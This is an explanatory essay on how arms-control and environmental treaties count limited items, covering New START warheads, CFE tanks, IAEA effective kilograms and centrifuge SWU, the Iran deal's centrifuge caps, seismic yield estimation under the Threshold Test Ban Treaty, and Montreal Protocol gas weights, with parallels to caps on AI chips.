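New START also required a unique identifier, such as a serial number, for each missile and bomber. START I had required one only for missiles on mobile launchers. An inspector could compare the number on a missile with the owner's declaration of what it held and where, and with the notices the owner had sent since. The two sides exchanged more than 25,000 notices over New START's life, according to NPR's *For the first time in decades, the U.S. and Russia have no limits* (2026).

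Bombers, however, counted as one warhead each, whatever they could carry. Neither side kept nuclear weapons on its bombers from day to day, so a count of what was on board would have given zero. But a bomber could carry far more than one. The 189 B-52s that counted as 1,968 warheads in 1990 would have counted as 189 under New START. New Paradigms Forum's *The “New START” Agreement* argues that for this reason the treaty might not have required any real cuts. It also argues that an earlier treaty had already set a range for both sides, and that a party at the bottom of that range would have had to remove only 150 warheads to reach 1,550, even without the bomber rule. Both are fair criticisms of the advertised reduction by a third, but they don't affect the count of warheads on missiles.

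### When the inspections stopped

The two sides paused inspections in March 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed them. According to The Kyiv Independent's *New START expires, frees US, Russia from decades of nuclear arms restrictions* (2026), Russia suspended its part in inspections after it began its full-scale war against Ukraine. In February 2023 it suspended its participation in the whole treaty. It said it would keep to the limits, but the United States could no longer open a missile to check.

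New START expired on 5 February 2026. Vladimir Putin had offered to keep its main limits for another year, but Trump did not formally respond, according to Reuters' *'New Start' nuclear treaty expires, removing key constraints on Russia and US*. Trump said he wanted a better treaty that included China. China refuses to join such talks because it has about 600 warheads, while Russia and the United States have around 4,000 each. Experts told Reuters that within a couple of years Russia and the United States could each deploy hundreds of warheads above the old limit.

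No binding limit has replaced the treaty. Two days after it expired, *(Just Like) New START is Over* (Lewis and Stein, 2026) discussed reports of a handshake deal to do nothing drastic for six months. When the six months ended, a source told the Russian newspaper Kommersant that no dialogue was under way and that Moscow saw no point in making new proposals (*Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего*, 2026). On 19 November, Trump, Xi and Putin declared in Shenzhen that nuclear war must never be fought and promised a dialogue on nuclear risks, but they set no timetable and announced no arms-control talks, according to Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026).

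### Tanks counted one by one

The Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe, signed in November 1990 by the 16 members of NATO and the six of the Warsaw Pact, covered far more items and far more kinds. It limited each alliance to 20,000 battle tanks, 30,000 other armoured combat vehicles, 20,000 artillery pieces, 6,800 combat aircraft and 2,000 attack helicopters between the Atlantic and the Urals.

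Within each category, every piece counted as one. A Soviet T-55, a design from the 1950s, used up as much of the allowance as an American M1 from the 1980s with much better armour and sights. Military analysts had a way to do better. The US Army's WEI/WUV method (weapon effectiveness indices and weighted unit values), from the 1970s, gave each weapon a score relative to a reference weapon of the same kind, based on such qualities as firepower, mobility and protection. Analysts multiplied the number of each weapon by its score, then by a weight for its category, and added up the results:

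Force score = sum over all weapons of (number × quality score × category weight)

With invented scores of 1.0 for an old tank and 1.3 for a new one, 100 old tanks and 50 new ones add up to 165 old-tank equivalents before the category weight is applied. Analysts could compare whole armies this way, even armies with different mixes of tanks, guns and infantry vehicles.

Such scores would have made a poor counting unit for a treaty. They depended on military judgement about how much armour is worth compared with speed, and how many infantry carriers equal one tank. The answers vary with the terrain and with who is attacking, and each alliance would have had a reason to argue for low scores for its own equipment and high scores for the other's. To agree on a score, the alliances would also have had to discuss the strength of armour and ammunition, which armies keep secret. Inspectors couldn't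 have checked a quality score by looking at the tanks in a depot, as they can with a count. Separate limits for the five categories also meant the negotiators didn't have to agree how many tanks a helicopter was worth.

Even a simple count of tanks requires a definition of a tank. The treaty set physical thresholds, including an unladen weight of at least 16.5 metric tons and a gun of at least 75 millimetres calibre that can rotate 360 degrees. A separate protocol listed the existing types in each category by name, so an inspector who recognised a vehicle as a T-72 did not have to weigh it. The parties supplied photographs and technical data for these types and could add new ones to the list without amending the treaty. Negotiators only had to agree that a new vehicle was a tank, not how good it was.

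The treaty led to the destruction or conversion of more than 50,000 pieces of equipment by the end of 1995. But it counted only equipment within its area, and the Soviet Union had moved tens of thousands of pieces out of that area, east of the Urals, before signing. Russia suspended its participation in 2007 and withdrew in November 2023, and the NATO members then suspended the treaty.

The simple count did not limit quality. If an alliance replaced 20,000 tanks that scored 1.0 with 20,000 that scored 1.3, its tank strength would rise by 30% on the analysts' measure, but the treaty's count would stay the same. NATO made use of this in the 1990s. The United States and Germany had modern tanks in excess of their limits, so they gave some of them to allies such as Greece and Turkey, which scrapped older tanks to make room under their own limits.

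## Uranium and centrifuges: effective kilograms and separative work

The treaty on conventional forces could count every tank as one because even an old tank is a weapon. Uranium is harder to count because most of it cannot be used directly in a bomb. Natural uranium is about 99.3% uranium-238 and 0.7% uranium-235, the isotope (variety of the element) that bombs and most reactors depend on. Enrichment raises the share of uranium-235, typically to 3–5% for power reactors and usually to about 90% for weapon-grade uranium.

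The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspects civilian nuclear sites in states that have promised not to build nuclear weapons. To decide how closely to watch each site, it needs a common unit for adding up plutonium, thorium and uranium of every grade.

### Material weighted by enrichment

That unit is the effective kilogram. Its definition appears in the IAEA's *The Structure and Content of Agreements Between the Agency and States* (1972), also known as INFCIRC/153, which is the model for the safeguards agreements that states sign with the agency:

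- Plutonium counts at its weight in kilograms.
- Uranium enriched to 1% or more counts at its weight in kilograms times the square of its enrichment.
- Uranium between 0.5% and 1%, which includes natural uranium, counts at its weight times 0.0001.
- Uranium at 0.5% or below, and thorium, count at their weight times 0.00005.

For example, 1,000 kg of reactor fuel enriched to 4% counts as 1.6 effective kilograms (1,000 × 0.04 × 0.04), while 25 kg of uranium enriched to 90% counts as 20.25 (25 × 0.9 × 0.9). The fuel contains more uranium-235 (40 kg against 22.5), but the weapon-grade uranium counts for almost 13 times as much because squaring counts enrichment twice. A kilogram of more highly enriched uranium contains more uranium-235 and also needs less further enrichment before it can be used in a bomb.

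A site's total in effective kilograms determines how much inspection it can expect. A site that normally uses more than one effective kilogram is a "facility", with fuller reporting duties. If its inventory and annual throughput are each no more than five effective kilograms, the IAEA may make only one routine inspection a year. Above five, the model agreement sets a maximum number of inspector-days, which rises with the number of effective kilograms for plants that work with plutonium or with uranium enriched above 5%. These rules limit inspections but not how much material the state may own.

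The IAEA uses another unit, the significant quantity, for its inspection goals. This is roughly the amount of material from which the agency can't rule out that someone could make a bomb, allowing for losses in processing. The IAEA's safeguards glossary sets it at 8 kg of plutonium. For uranium at 20% or more it is 25 kg of contained uranium-235, and for uranium below 20% it is 75 kg. The two units give quite different weights to the same materials:

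| Material | Weight of one significant quantity | The same amount in effective kilograms |
|---|---|---|
| Plutonium | 8 kg | 8 |
| Uranium at 90% | 27.8 kg | 22.5 |
| Uranium at 20% | 125 kg | 5 |
| Uranium at 4% | 1,875 kg | 3 |
| Natural uranium | 10,000 kg | 1 |

Inspectors aim to be able to conclude that nobody has diverted one significant quantity or more from a site during an accounting period. How often they need to check depends on how long it would take to turn the material into bomb parts. The IAEA estimates 7–10 days for weapon-usable metal and 3–12 months for low-enriched uranium.

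The number of significant quantities in a stock of uranium jumps at 20% enrichment. A stock of 370 kg at 19.9% is just under one significant quantity, but the same weight at 20% is almost three. In a cap, such a jump would encourage states to stockpile just below the threshold. Here it mostly affects where inspectors spend their time, so states have less reason to exploit it or to dispute the factors. The current glossary still uses the 1972 definition of the effective kilogram.

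### Measuring a centrifuge

The machines that enrich uranium are a closer parallel to AI chips. They have both civilian and military uses, they work in large connected groups, and engineers keep improving them. A centrifuge spins uranium hexafluoride gas so fast that the slightly heavier uranium-238 tends towards the wall. One machine separates the isotopes only a little, so operators connect many centrifuges in a cascade.

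The measure of this work is the separative work unit (SWU). Enrichment splits a feed of weight F into an enriched product of weight P and a depleted waste of weight W. If f, p and w are their shares of uranium-235, then:

Separative work = P × V(p) + W × V(w) − F × V(f), where V(x) = (2x − 1) × ln(x ÷ (1 − x))

V is zero for an even mixture and grows as a mixture gets purer in either isotope. The formula therefore measures how much purer the product and waste are, taken together, than the feed. If the weights are in kilograms, the result is in SWU.

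A large power reactor needs 25 tons of fuel a year, enriched to 3.75% uranium-235. According to the Washington Institute, a think tank, making this fuel from 210 tons of natural uranium takes 120,000 SWU, and the formula gives the same result. One significant quantity of uranium enriched to 90% takes only about 5,400 SWU if the waste still contains 0.3% uranium-235. A plant that can fuel one such reactor could therefore make enough material for about 22 bombs a year.

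A centrifuge's output in SWU per year is hard for outsiders to establish. Iran's basic centrifuge, the IR-1, is the best documented. Iran Watch's *Iran's Centrifuges* (2025) puts its output at about 0.8 SWU a year, calculated from production figures in IAEA reports. The Institute for Science and International Security's *A Comprehensive Survey of Iran's Advanced Centrifuges* gives 0.5–1.0 for machines in production cascades. Iran initially claimed 2–3, according to The Iran Primer's *Iran's Centrifuges*. After two groups of specialists had publicly disagreed about the figure, the blog Arms Control Wonk (2009) concluded that it could not be determined from open sources.

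Estimates for later models rest on less evidence. Iran Watch rates the IR-2m and IR-4 at 4–5 SWU a year because they derive from a Pakistani machine with that output. The Institute for Science and International Security estimates about 5.25 for the IR-6, while Iran claims 10. Iran Watch gives 16–24 for the IR-8 and 34–50 for the IR-9, and the upper figures are again Iranian claims. Iran had installed one of each by May 2025.

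Some of the disagreement may come from the unit. Specialists normally count only the weight of the uranium, but some count the whole uranium hexafluoride gas, which makes the figure 1.47 times higher. If Iran's figure of 10 for the IR-6 is based on the whole gas, it equals 6.8 in the usual unit. The starred speeds in Nvidia's data sheets can mislead readers in a similar way.

### The 2015 deal: a cap on one model

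In 2015 Iran agreed with the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Russia, China and the European Union to restrict its nuclear programme in return for relief from sanctions. It was not a reciprocal limit, since only Iran accepted a cap on its machines. The technical terms are in *Annex I*, which the EU's diplomatic service hosts (EEAS's *Annex I*). The main ones for uranium were:

- Iran could enrich with no more than 5,060 IR-1 centrifuges, in no more than 30 cascades, for 10 years.
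- It could not enrich above 3.67% for 15 years.
- It could keep no more than 300 kg of uranium hexafluoride at up to 3.67%, or the equivalent in other chemical forms, for 15 years.

All enrichment had to take place at Natanz. Another 1,044 IR-1s could stay at the underground Fordow site, but no uranium was allowed there for 15 years.

Iran had to take its IR-2m machines out of service and store them under IAEA monitoring. It could test small numbers of the IR-4, IR-5, IR-6 and IR-8 with uranium, but only if no enriched uranium accumulated. For the IR-6 and IR-8, for example, Iran had to recombine the enriched and depleted streams through welded pipes. It could model new types on computers, but for 10 years it needed approval from a joint commission of the parties to build a prototype for mechanical testing.

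Annex I caps "enrichment capacity" as a number of IR-1 centrifuges rather than an amount of separative work. There was no table for converting between models. The parties didn't have to agree how many IR-1s an IR-6 was worth, because Iran could not put an IR-6 into production.

Annex I doesn't explain why it caps the number of machines rather than their SWU, but uncertainty about output is a plausible reason. At 0.8 SWU each, 5,060 IR-1s produce about 4,050 SWU a year. If the deal had set that total as the cap, Iran could have argued for anything between 4,050 machines at 1.0 SWU and 8,100 at 0.5. Inspectors can count machines, whereas output also depends on how well the operator runs them and how many break. The parties agreed to work out a procedure for measuring the performance of the IR-1, IR-2m and IR-4, but the results did not change the cap.

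The cap also specified that the cascades stay "in their current configurations". Without those words, Iran could have rearranged the same machines to reach higher enrichment faster. (With AI chips, better training methods can similarly raise what a fixed stock can do.)

### From machines to months

The negotiators cared about breakout time, which is how long Iran would need to make enough weapon-grade uranium for one bomb if it openly abandoned the limits at its known sites. PBS's *Draft nuclear deal limits Iran's uranium centrifuges* reported that, before the deal, Washington estimated this time at two to three months and wanted at least a year. US officials insisted that the number of machines alone was not an adequate measure. During the talks, the United States first proposed 1,500 IR-1 centrifuges, according to FPRI's *Seven Problems with John Kerry's Iranian Nuclear Clock* (2015), and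 later floated 4,000.

The limit on stock mattered because enriched uranium is "stored enrichment work", a phrase FPRI quotes from the physicists Frank von Hippel and Alex Glaser. By the formula above, the permitted 300 kg of gas represented about 940 SWU of completed work. Starting with the full 300 kg, Iran would have needed about 4,400 more SWU for one bomb, or 13 months' work for 5,060 IR-1s. That agrees with the American figure of a year. The Bipartisan Policy Center's *Can Iran Gain Nuclear Weapons Capability While Complying with the Deal?* points out that the American figure depended on both the machine limit and the stock limit. With about 1,200 kg of the same gas, the same machines would have needed little more than four months.

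The next table keeps the number of machines at 5,060 and the stock at 300 kg, and changes only the model:

| Model | SWU per machine per year | SWU per year from 5,060 machines | Days to material for one bomb |
|---|---|---|---|
| IR-1 | 0.8 (range 0.5–1.0) | 4,050 (2,530–5,060) | 400 (320–640) |
| IR-2m or IR-4 | 4–5 | 20,200–25,300 | 64–80 |
| IR-6 | 5.25–10 | 26,600–50,600 | 32–61 |
| IR-8 | 16–24 | 81,000–121,400 | 13–20 |
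| IR-9 | 34–50 | 172,000–253,000 | 6–9 |

These simple estimates assume that every machine runs at its rated output from the first day, and they leave out the time needed to rearrange cascades and to turn the gas into a weapon. But the differences between the rows are large enough that correcting for these factors would not erase them. If the deal had limited Iran to 5,060 centrifuges without naming the model, Iran could have switched to the IR-6 and cut its breakout time from about a year to one or two months without exceeding the cap.

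A ban on newer models has to end, or the owner's technology stays frozen. Iran was due to start phasing out the IR-1 after 10 years. Under its long-term plan, it would then build up its IR-2m and IR-4 cascades, and after year 13 it apparently faced no restriction on their numbers, according to the Institute for Science and International Security's *Iran's Long Term Enrichment Plan* (2016). A similar rule for AI chips would let the parties run only H100s, for example, for a decade. Iran accepted the rule when it had not yet put its better centrifuges into production, whereas Nvidia already sells chips two generations newer than the H100.

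Some experts thought breakout time was the wrong measure. NTI's *Visualizing Centrifuge Limits Under Iran Deal* notes that many found the breakout scenario artificial, because Iran was unlikely to start a crisis by racing to a single bomb at a site that inspectors were watching. Some of them worried more about secret plants, which limits on declared machines do not address unless inspectors can also tell whether any machines are missing.

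### Following the parts

The monitoring therefore covered materials and parts well before they reached an enrichment hall. For 25 years, the IAEA was to track all the uranium ore concentrate that Iran produced or acquired, making it harder to supply a secret enrichment plant. For 20 years, it was to track centrifuge rotor tubes and bellows, the flexible joints between them. Iran had to give the agency an inventory of these parts, and inspectors could count and number every one, including those inside finished machines. Iran also had to declare the equipment used to make them, such as the machines that wind carbon fibre into tubes, and let the IAEA monitor it continuously.

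New production was limited too. Iran had to replace broken IR-1s from its stored surplus, and the IAEA had to confirm that a machine had failed before Iran removed it. Iran could make more IR-1s only once that surplus fell to 500, and no faster than machines were breaking.

At Natanz, inspectors could ask for access every day, and instruments measured enrichment online. If Iran and the IAEA could not settle a request for access to an undeclared site within 14 days, the joint commission had 7 days to advise on a solution, by a vote of five of its eight members if necessary. Iran then had 3 more days to carry it out.

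Iran carried out the initial cuts. It removed more than 13,000 centrifuges, two-thirds of its total, and eliminated 98% of its uranium stockpile, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation.

### After 2018

Donald Trump withdrew the United States from the deal in 2018 and reimposed sanctions, and Iran began to breach the limits in mid-2019. According to the Iran Primer, Iran started enriching with IR-2m and IR-4 machines at Natanz in late 2020, ended IAEA monitoring of centrifuge production in February 2021, and began producing uranium enriched to 60% with IR-4s and IR-6s that April.

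From then on, the number of centrifuges was a poor measure of Iran's capacity. Iran Watch's figures for late May 2025 show about 18,000 centrifuges producing enriched uranium at declared sites, 3.6 times the old cap. At the outputs given above, they could do roughly 52,000 to 72,000 SWU a year, or 13 to 18 times what the deal had allowed. The 7,260 IR-1s among them made up 40% of the machines but only about a tenth of the capacity.

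Iran's stock of enriched uranium had grown even more than its enrichment capacity. The IAEA estimated that Iran held about 440 kg of uranium enriched to 60% before the strikes of June 2025. Producing that much takes about 55,000 SWU, almost 14 years of work for the 5,060 permitted IR-1s. Enriching enough of it from 60% to 90% for one bomb would take only about 60 SWU, around 1% of the work needed when starting from natural uranium. Iran Watch's *Iran's Nuclear Timetable* estimated that Iran might be able to enrich enough uranium for five weapons within about a week.

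Better machines also make a secret plant easier to hide, since it needs fewer of them. The Iran Primer estimates that a site twice the size of a professional ice-hockey rink, filled with IR-6s, could turn natural uranium into enough material for one weapon in two and a half months. Storing such machines would solve only part of the problem. According to JNS's *Iran accelerated its deployment of advanced centrifuges*, the Institute for Science and International Security warned that breakout would take five to six months if Iran stored its advanced centrifuges instead of destroying them.

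Without monitoring of production, outsiders lost track of how many centrifuges Iran had. Britain, France and Germany said in June 2024 that the IAEA knew neither their number nor their location. In June 2025, Israel and the United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites and destroyed or badly damaged its known enrichment plants, apart from a newly declared one at Isfahan, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). Further strikes hit nuclear facilities in the war that began in February 2026.

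The 2015 deal and its caps on machines, stock and enrichment level are no longer in force. Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take 'steps' towards inspections* (2026) calls the deal "now-defunct". No talks on new limits have begun since the latest war broke out, according to the newspaper Asharq Al-Awsat. Iran's older safeguards agreement with the IAEA remains. Iran passed a law in July 2025 to suspend cooperation with the agency, but the IAEA's director general maintains that a state can't suspend such an agreement, according to his November 2026 report, published by the Iranian news site Tabnak.

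In practice, inspectors have been able to visit only the Bushehr power plant. The IAEA cannot confirm where the 440 kg is, and in September 2026 its board referred Iran to the UN Security Council for non-compliance. The agency still does not know exactly where the Isfahan enrichment plant is, seventeen months after Iran declared it on 12 June 2025. Inspectors had planned to visit the plant on 13 June, the day Israel's bombing began.

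## Nuclear tests limited by yield: the Threshold Test Ban Treaty

In July 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union signed the Threshold Test Ban Treaty, which barred underground nuclear weapon tests with a yield above 150 kilotons from 31 March 1976. Yield is the energy an explosion releases, and one kiloton is the energy of 1,000 tons of TNT. Inspectors can count centrifuges, but outsiders have to estimate yield from the explosion's effects. The two countries had already agreed in 1963 to stop testing in the atmosphere, in space and under water, so the new limit covered every weapon test they could still carry out.

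A 150-kiloton bomb is about ten times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima. The largest Soviet test, in 1961, had reached about 50,000 kilotons. The 150-kiloton limit was a political choice. A Soviet negotiator recalls in *On the Threshold Test Ban Treaties of 1974-76* (2007) that his delegation left the number to the two countries' leaders and expected them to choose a number like 100, 200 or 300. A companion treaty of 1976 set the same limit for individual peaceful explosions, so neither side could evade the first treaty by calling a weapon test peaceful. The US Senate did not approve either treaty for more than a decade, but both governments said they would respect the limit.

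### From a tremor to a yield

An underground explosion sends waves through the Earth much as an earthquake does, and American seismic stations outside the Soviet Union could record them. From the size of the waves, corrected for distance, seismologists calculate a magnitude, which they relate to yield by an equation of this form:

M = A + B × log₁₀(Y) + bias correction

M is the magnitude and Y the yield in kilotons. A and B are constants that come from explosions of known yield, and the last term allows for differences between test sites. The United States kept its own constants secret, according to the Office of Technology Assessment's *Seismic Verification of Nuclear Testing Treaties* (1988), a study for Congress. But Evernden and Marsh (1987), in *Yields of US and Soviet nuclear tests*, published a formula for large explosions at the US test site in Nevada. Rearranged, it is:

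M = 3.96 + 0.8 × log₁₀(Y)

A 150-kiloton test in Nevada therefore has a magnitude of about 5.7. Doubling the yield to 300 kilotons adds only 0.24, so a fairly small error in the magnitude produces a large error in the estimated yield.

### The same magnitude at two sites

These magnitudes come from P waves, compression waves that travel deep through the Earth. Under Nevada they pass through unusually hot and perhaps partly molten rock, which absorbs much of their energy. The main Soviet site, at Semipalatinsk in Kazakhstan, lies on old, cold rock that transmits them strongly. An explosion of a given yield therefore produced a higher magnitude at Semipalatinsk than in Nevada, so applying the Nevada formula to Soviet tests without a correction would overestimate their yields.

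The largest Soviet tests of the late 1970s and early 1980s had magnitudes of about 6.2. With the Nevada formula, the yield depends heavily on the correction:

| Bias correction (magnitude units) | Where it comes from | Yield at magnitude 6.2 (kilotons) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Treating Semipalatinsk like Nevada | 631 |
| 0.20 | US government, from 1977 | 355 |
| 0.35 | Middle of the range that seismologists later accepted | 230 |
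| 0.45 | Evernden and Marsh's estimate for Semipalatinsk | 173 |

Seismologists could estimate the correction without visiting the Soviet site by comparing P waves with surface waves, which largely bypass the deep hot rock and so give similar results at both sites. Without a correction, P waves gave yields for Soviet tests three to four times as high as surface waves did. Seismologists could also use P-wave arrival times, which the Soviet Union published for a station at Semipalatinsk, because waves that lose more energy on the way also tend to arrive later.

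Even the last row of the table gives a yield above 150 kilotons. Evernden and Marsh thought that slight errors in the formula or differences in the rock could explain the excess. Seismologists later normalised a formula to Semipalatinsk, based partly on yields that Soviet scientists published in 1989. It puts magnitude 6.2 at about 150 kilotons. The comparison is rough because the later formula uses recalculated magnitudes, but it shows that the yield estimate depended on the formula's constants as well as the correction.

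### The charge of cheating

According to Evernden and Marsh, studies within the US Defense Department identified the bias in the early 1970s, but the government did not accept it until 1977. It chose a correction of 0.20, although the evidence pointed to at least 0.40. Evernden was defending his own earlier research, but the Office of Technology Assessment also reports that expert panels repeatedly called for a larger correction and the government raised it several times.

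In March 1987 the Reagan administration told Congress that several Soviet tests were a "likely violation" of the treaty. The arguments for the charge included the tests' high magnitudes and their timing. In the first years after the limit took effect, the largest Soviet tests rose from magnitude 5.8 to 6.2, so their yields roughly tripled, whatever the correction. The later tests were far above the limit if the earlier ones had been at it, but nobody had shown that they were. The Soviet Union may simply have moved its larger tests to Semipalatinsk from its other site, on the Arctic islands of Novaya Zemlya.

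The Office of Technology Assessment found that about 10 of more than 200 Soviet tests since 1974 might have best estimates above the 150-kiloton limit, depending on the method. The same methods put about as many American tests above the limit. Statistical studies of the Soviet programme, including one by the US weapons laboratory at Livermore, found the overall pattern consistent with compliance.

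### A reading of 150 kilotons

The US government put the uncertainty of its seismic estimates at a factor of two. If a test was estimated at 150 kilotons, there was a 95 percent chance that its true yield was between 75 and 300 kilotons. The Defense Department told the Senate in 1987 that a Soviet test with that estimate might therefore have been twice the legal limit.

A 300-kiloton test would be measured as 150 or less only about once in 40 times, because the 5% of measurements outside the range are split between its two ends. Two such tests would both escape notice about once in 1,600 times. Senator Daniel Patrick Moynihan pointed out at a hearing that the error could also make a violation look worse, since a 300-kiloton test might be measured as 450.

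Uncertainty could also make a compliant country look as if it had violated the treaty. The Office of Technology Assessment calculated that if the Soviet Union carried out 20 tests at exactly 150 kilotons, there was a 92% chance that at least one would appear to be 225 kilotons or more.

These odds apply only to random error, which changes unpredictably from one test to the next. A wrong bias correction shifts every reading in the same direction, so more tests don't average it out. Too large a correction would let the other side exceed the limit repeatedly without appearing to, while one that was too small, as in 1977, would make an honest party appear to cheat repeatedly.

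### Calibration and its price

The usual remedy is to calibrate the indirect measure against cases where the true value is known. An inspector who estimated computation from electricity use would need to do the same. For calibration, the 1974 treaty required each side to give the other geological data and the yields of two explosions from each geologically distinct testing area. But the exchange would start only after ratification, and the Senate held back partly because it doubted that the United States could measure Soviet yields well enough. The treaty also gave neither side a way to check the yields the other reported.

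From 1983 the Reagan administration pressed for measurements at the test site, using hydrodynamic methods. In the American version, CORRTEX, a crew drills a second hole about ten metres from the bomb's and lowers an electrical cable into it. When the bomb explodes, the shock wave crushes and short-circuits the cable from the bottom up. Instruments at the surface record how fast the intact part shortens, which shows how fast the shock wave is expanding, and a more powerful explosion drives a faster wave.

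The claimed accuracy was much better than a factor of two, but seismologists expected to match it once they had calibrated the Soviet site:

| Method | Factor of uncertainty | 95% range for a reading of 150 kilotons |
|---|---|---|
| Seismic method the US government used | 2 | 75–300 |
| Several kinds of seismic wave combined, site not calibrated | 1.5–1.6 | 100–225 at best |
| Several kinds of seismic wave combined, site calibrated | 1.3 | 115–195 |
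| CORRTEX at the test site | 1.3 | 115–195 |

Supporters of CORRTEX called it a "direct" measurement. Lamb (1988) rejected this distinction in *Monitoring Yields of Underground Nuclear Tests Using Hydrodynamic Methods*, because both CORRTEX and seismic monitoring infer the yield from a signal that has travelled through rock. CORRTEX results also depend on the rock's type and water content. The method requires a foreign crew at every test it measures, and it can't detect a secret test elsewhere.

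Scientists can estimate an explosion's yield still more accurately, to within about 10%, by analysing its radioactive products. But they may need to know something about the bomb's design to do so, and the products can reveal more about that design. For these reasons, negotiators did not usually consider this method for checking treaties.

The United States also changed the accuracy it demanded. In 1974 it accepted a factor of two, which was about 2.5 by the stricter statistical convention of the 1980s. The Reagan administration wanted a factor of 1.3. The Office of Technology Assessment reports that many people thought the administration chose this figure only because CORRTEX could meet it. Van der Vink and Paine go further and argue that opponents of a test ban misrepresented the uncertainties to keep testing going. Van der Vink directed the Office's study, so his criticism isn't independent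 of it.

### The Joint Verification Experiment

In December 1987 the two governments agreed to measure each other's explosions, in what is known as the Joint Verification Experiment. Soviet scientists went to Nevada and took hydrodynamic measurements of a test called Kearsarge on 17 August 1988. American scientists did the same at Semipalatinsk on 14 September. Each explosion had to yield between 100 and 150 kilotons.

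Seismologists could then compare the magnitudes recorded at distant stations with a yield that both sides had measured up close. *Seismic Source Size and Yield for Nuclear Explosions*, a chapter in a NATO series, reports that the results agreed with earlier estimates of the bias, around 0.35 magnitude units. The governments had not published the exact yields when the chapter appeared, so this conclusion assumes that both tests fell within the agreed range. By the Nevada formula, going from 100 to 150 kilotons raises the magnitude by about 0.14. The comparison was therefore a fairly coarse test of the correction, but it was precise enough to show that the two sites could not be treated alike.

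Sykes and Ekstrom (1989), in *Comparison of Seismic and Hydrodynamic Yield Determinations*, estimated the yield of the Semipalatinsk test at 113 kilotons by combining surface waves with body waves (waves through the Earth's interior, such as P waves). They used calibration curves that seismologists had derived before the experiment. The estimate fell within the agreed range, which supports the seismic method.

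A new calibration correction also changes the yield estimate for every past test at the same site. Before the experiment, the Office of Technology Assessment noted that a government that had cheated would have good reason to refuse it.

### The 1990 protocol

After the experiment, the two governments negotiated a new verification protocol, and the treaty entered into force on 11 December 1990, more than 16 years after they signed it. Under the protocol, a test's planned yield determined how the other side could check it, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation. Above 35 kilotons, the other side could carry out an on-site inspection. Above 50 kilotons, it could take hydrodynamic measurements at the test site and seismic measurements at stations inside the testing country.

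The three designated stations in the United States were in Oklahoma, South Dakota and Washington state, and the three in the Soviet Union were at Arti, Novosibirsk and Obninsk. The stations were close enough to the test sites to record Lg waves, a type of surface wave less sensitive than P waves to the rock beneath a site. Once calibrated with a few hydrodynamic measurements, the Lg readings could give reliable yields for other tests.

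The testing party declared the planned yield itself, and might have understated it to keep inspectors away. But if it had declared 30 kilotons and set off 160, the yield would have been more than five times the declared figure. The old seismic method was accurate only to within a factor of two, but it would probably have exposed a gap that large. It was therefore good enough to detect when a party had wrongly avoided the more precise method.

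The protocol also defined a test, counting two or more explosions as one if they took place within a tenth of a second of each other and inside a circle two kilometres across. Distant seismic stations would have struggled to tell such explosions apart.

### Slight, unintended breaches

A weapon designer can't predict a yield exactly. The Nuclear Museum gives the example of a bomb expected to yield 145 kilotons that turns out more powerful. The Soviets raised this problem in spring 1974, before the treaty was signed. By 1976 the two governments had agreed that one or two "slight, unintended breaches" a year would not count as violations. Such breaches would still be a cause for concern, and either side could ask for consultations about them.

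The understanding set how often a party could exceed the limit by accident and what would happen next, but not how large a slight breach could be. It also covered only the tester's error in predicting the yield, so the observer's error in measuring it needed a separate margin. The Office of Technology Assessment compared this margin to the leeway police give drivers. If the limit is 55 miles per hour, the police don't ticket a driver whose speed reads as 58.7, the equivalent of 160 kilotons, but they do ticket drivers above 65. By that standard, a reading would have to reach about 180 to 190 kilotons before the other side could conclude that a violation was likely.

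A party could exploit such a margin by testing slightly over the limit once or twice and calling it an accident. The Office of Technology Assessment therefore advised negotiators to set a limit where a small excess would bring little military benefit. The same advice would apply to a chip cap with a margin for counting errors. But a margin for small breaches could not have made up for poor calibration. The correction that Washington adopted in 1977 put a Soviet test of magnitude 6.2 at 355 kilotons, more than twice the treaty's 150-kiloton limit.

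## Gases counted by their effect: the ozone and climate treaties

The Threshold Test Ban Treaty limited explosions individually, so nobody had to add them up. The treaties on the ozone layer and the climate cover dozens of gases, and a ton of one can do thousands of times as much damage as a ton of another. The Montreal Protocol of 1987 limits gases that destroy ozone in the upper atmosphere, where it absorbs harmful ultraviolet light. The best known are CFCs (chlorofluorocarbons), which manufacturers once used in refrigerators, spray cans and foam.

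### A weight for each gas

The protocol gives each gas an ozone-depleting potential, an estimate of how much ozone a ton of it destroys compared with a ton of CFC-11. Under the Ozone Secretariat's *Article 3*, the treaty's rule for counting, a party multiplies its tons of each gas by this weight and adds up the results within a group of related gases:

Calculated level = sum over the gases in a group of (metric tons × ozone-depleting potential)

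A party works this out for its production, imports and exports. Its consumption is production plus imports minus exports. The annexes to the *1987 Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1987) list the weights. They now also list many gases' global warming potential, which compares a gas's warming effect over 100 years with that of the same weight of carbon dioxide:

| Gas | Group | Ozone-depleting potential | Global warming potential |
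|---|---|---|---|
| CFC-11 | CFCs | 1.0 | 4,750 |
| CFC-113 | CFCs | 0.8 | 6,130 |
| Halon-1301 | Halons | 10.0 | none listed |
| HCFC-141b | HCFCs | 0.11 | 725 |
| HCFC-22 | HCFCs | 0.055 | 1,810 |

HCFCs are related to CFCs but do less damage to ozone, and industry adopted them as a stopgap. From 2004, developed countries had to keep their HCFC consumption to 65% of a baseline. Suppose a country's baseline consists of 6,000 tons of HCFC-141b and 4,000 tons of HCFC-22. Weighting these gases by their ozone-depleting potentials, 0.11 and 0.055, gives a calculated level of 660 + 220 = 880, so the country's limit is 572. If it replaces all its HCFC-141b with HCFC-22, ton for ton, its level falls to 550, which meets the limit even though the country still uses 10,000 tons of gas.

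This is how a weighted basket should work, since the switch does reduce the damage to ozone and the country can choose the cheapest way to comply. But by the weights in the last column, the same switch raises the country's contribution to warming by 56%. A weight captures only the effect it was designed for. (H100-equivalents in draft agreements on AI are weights of this kind too.)

A party can substitute one gas for another only within a group. It can't make up for an extra ton of halon-1301 by giving up ten tons of CFC-11, even though their weighted amounts are equal. But it can transfer part of its production allowance to another party, as long as their combined production stays within their combined limits.

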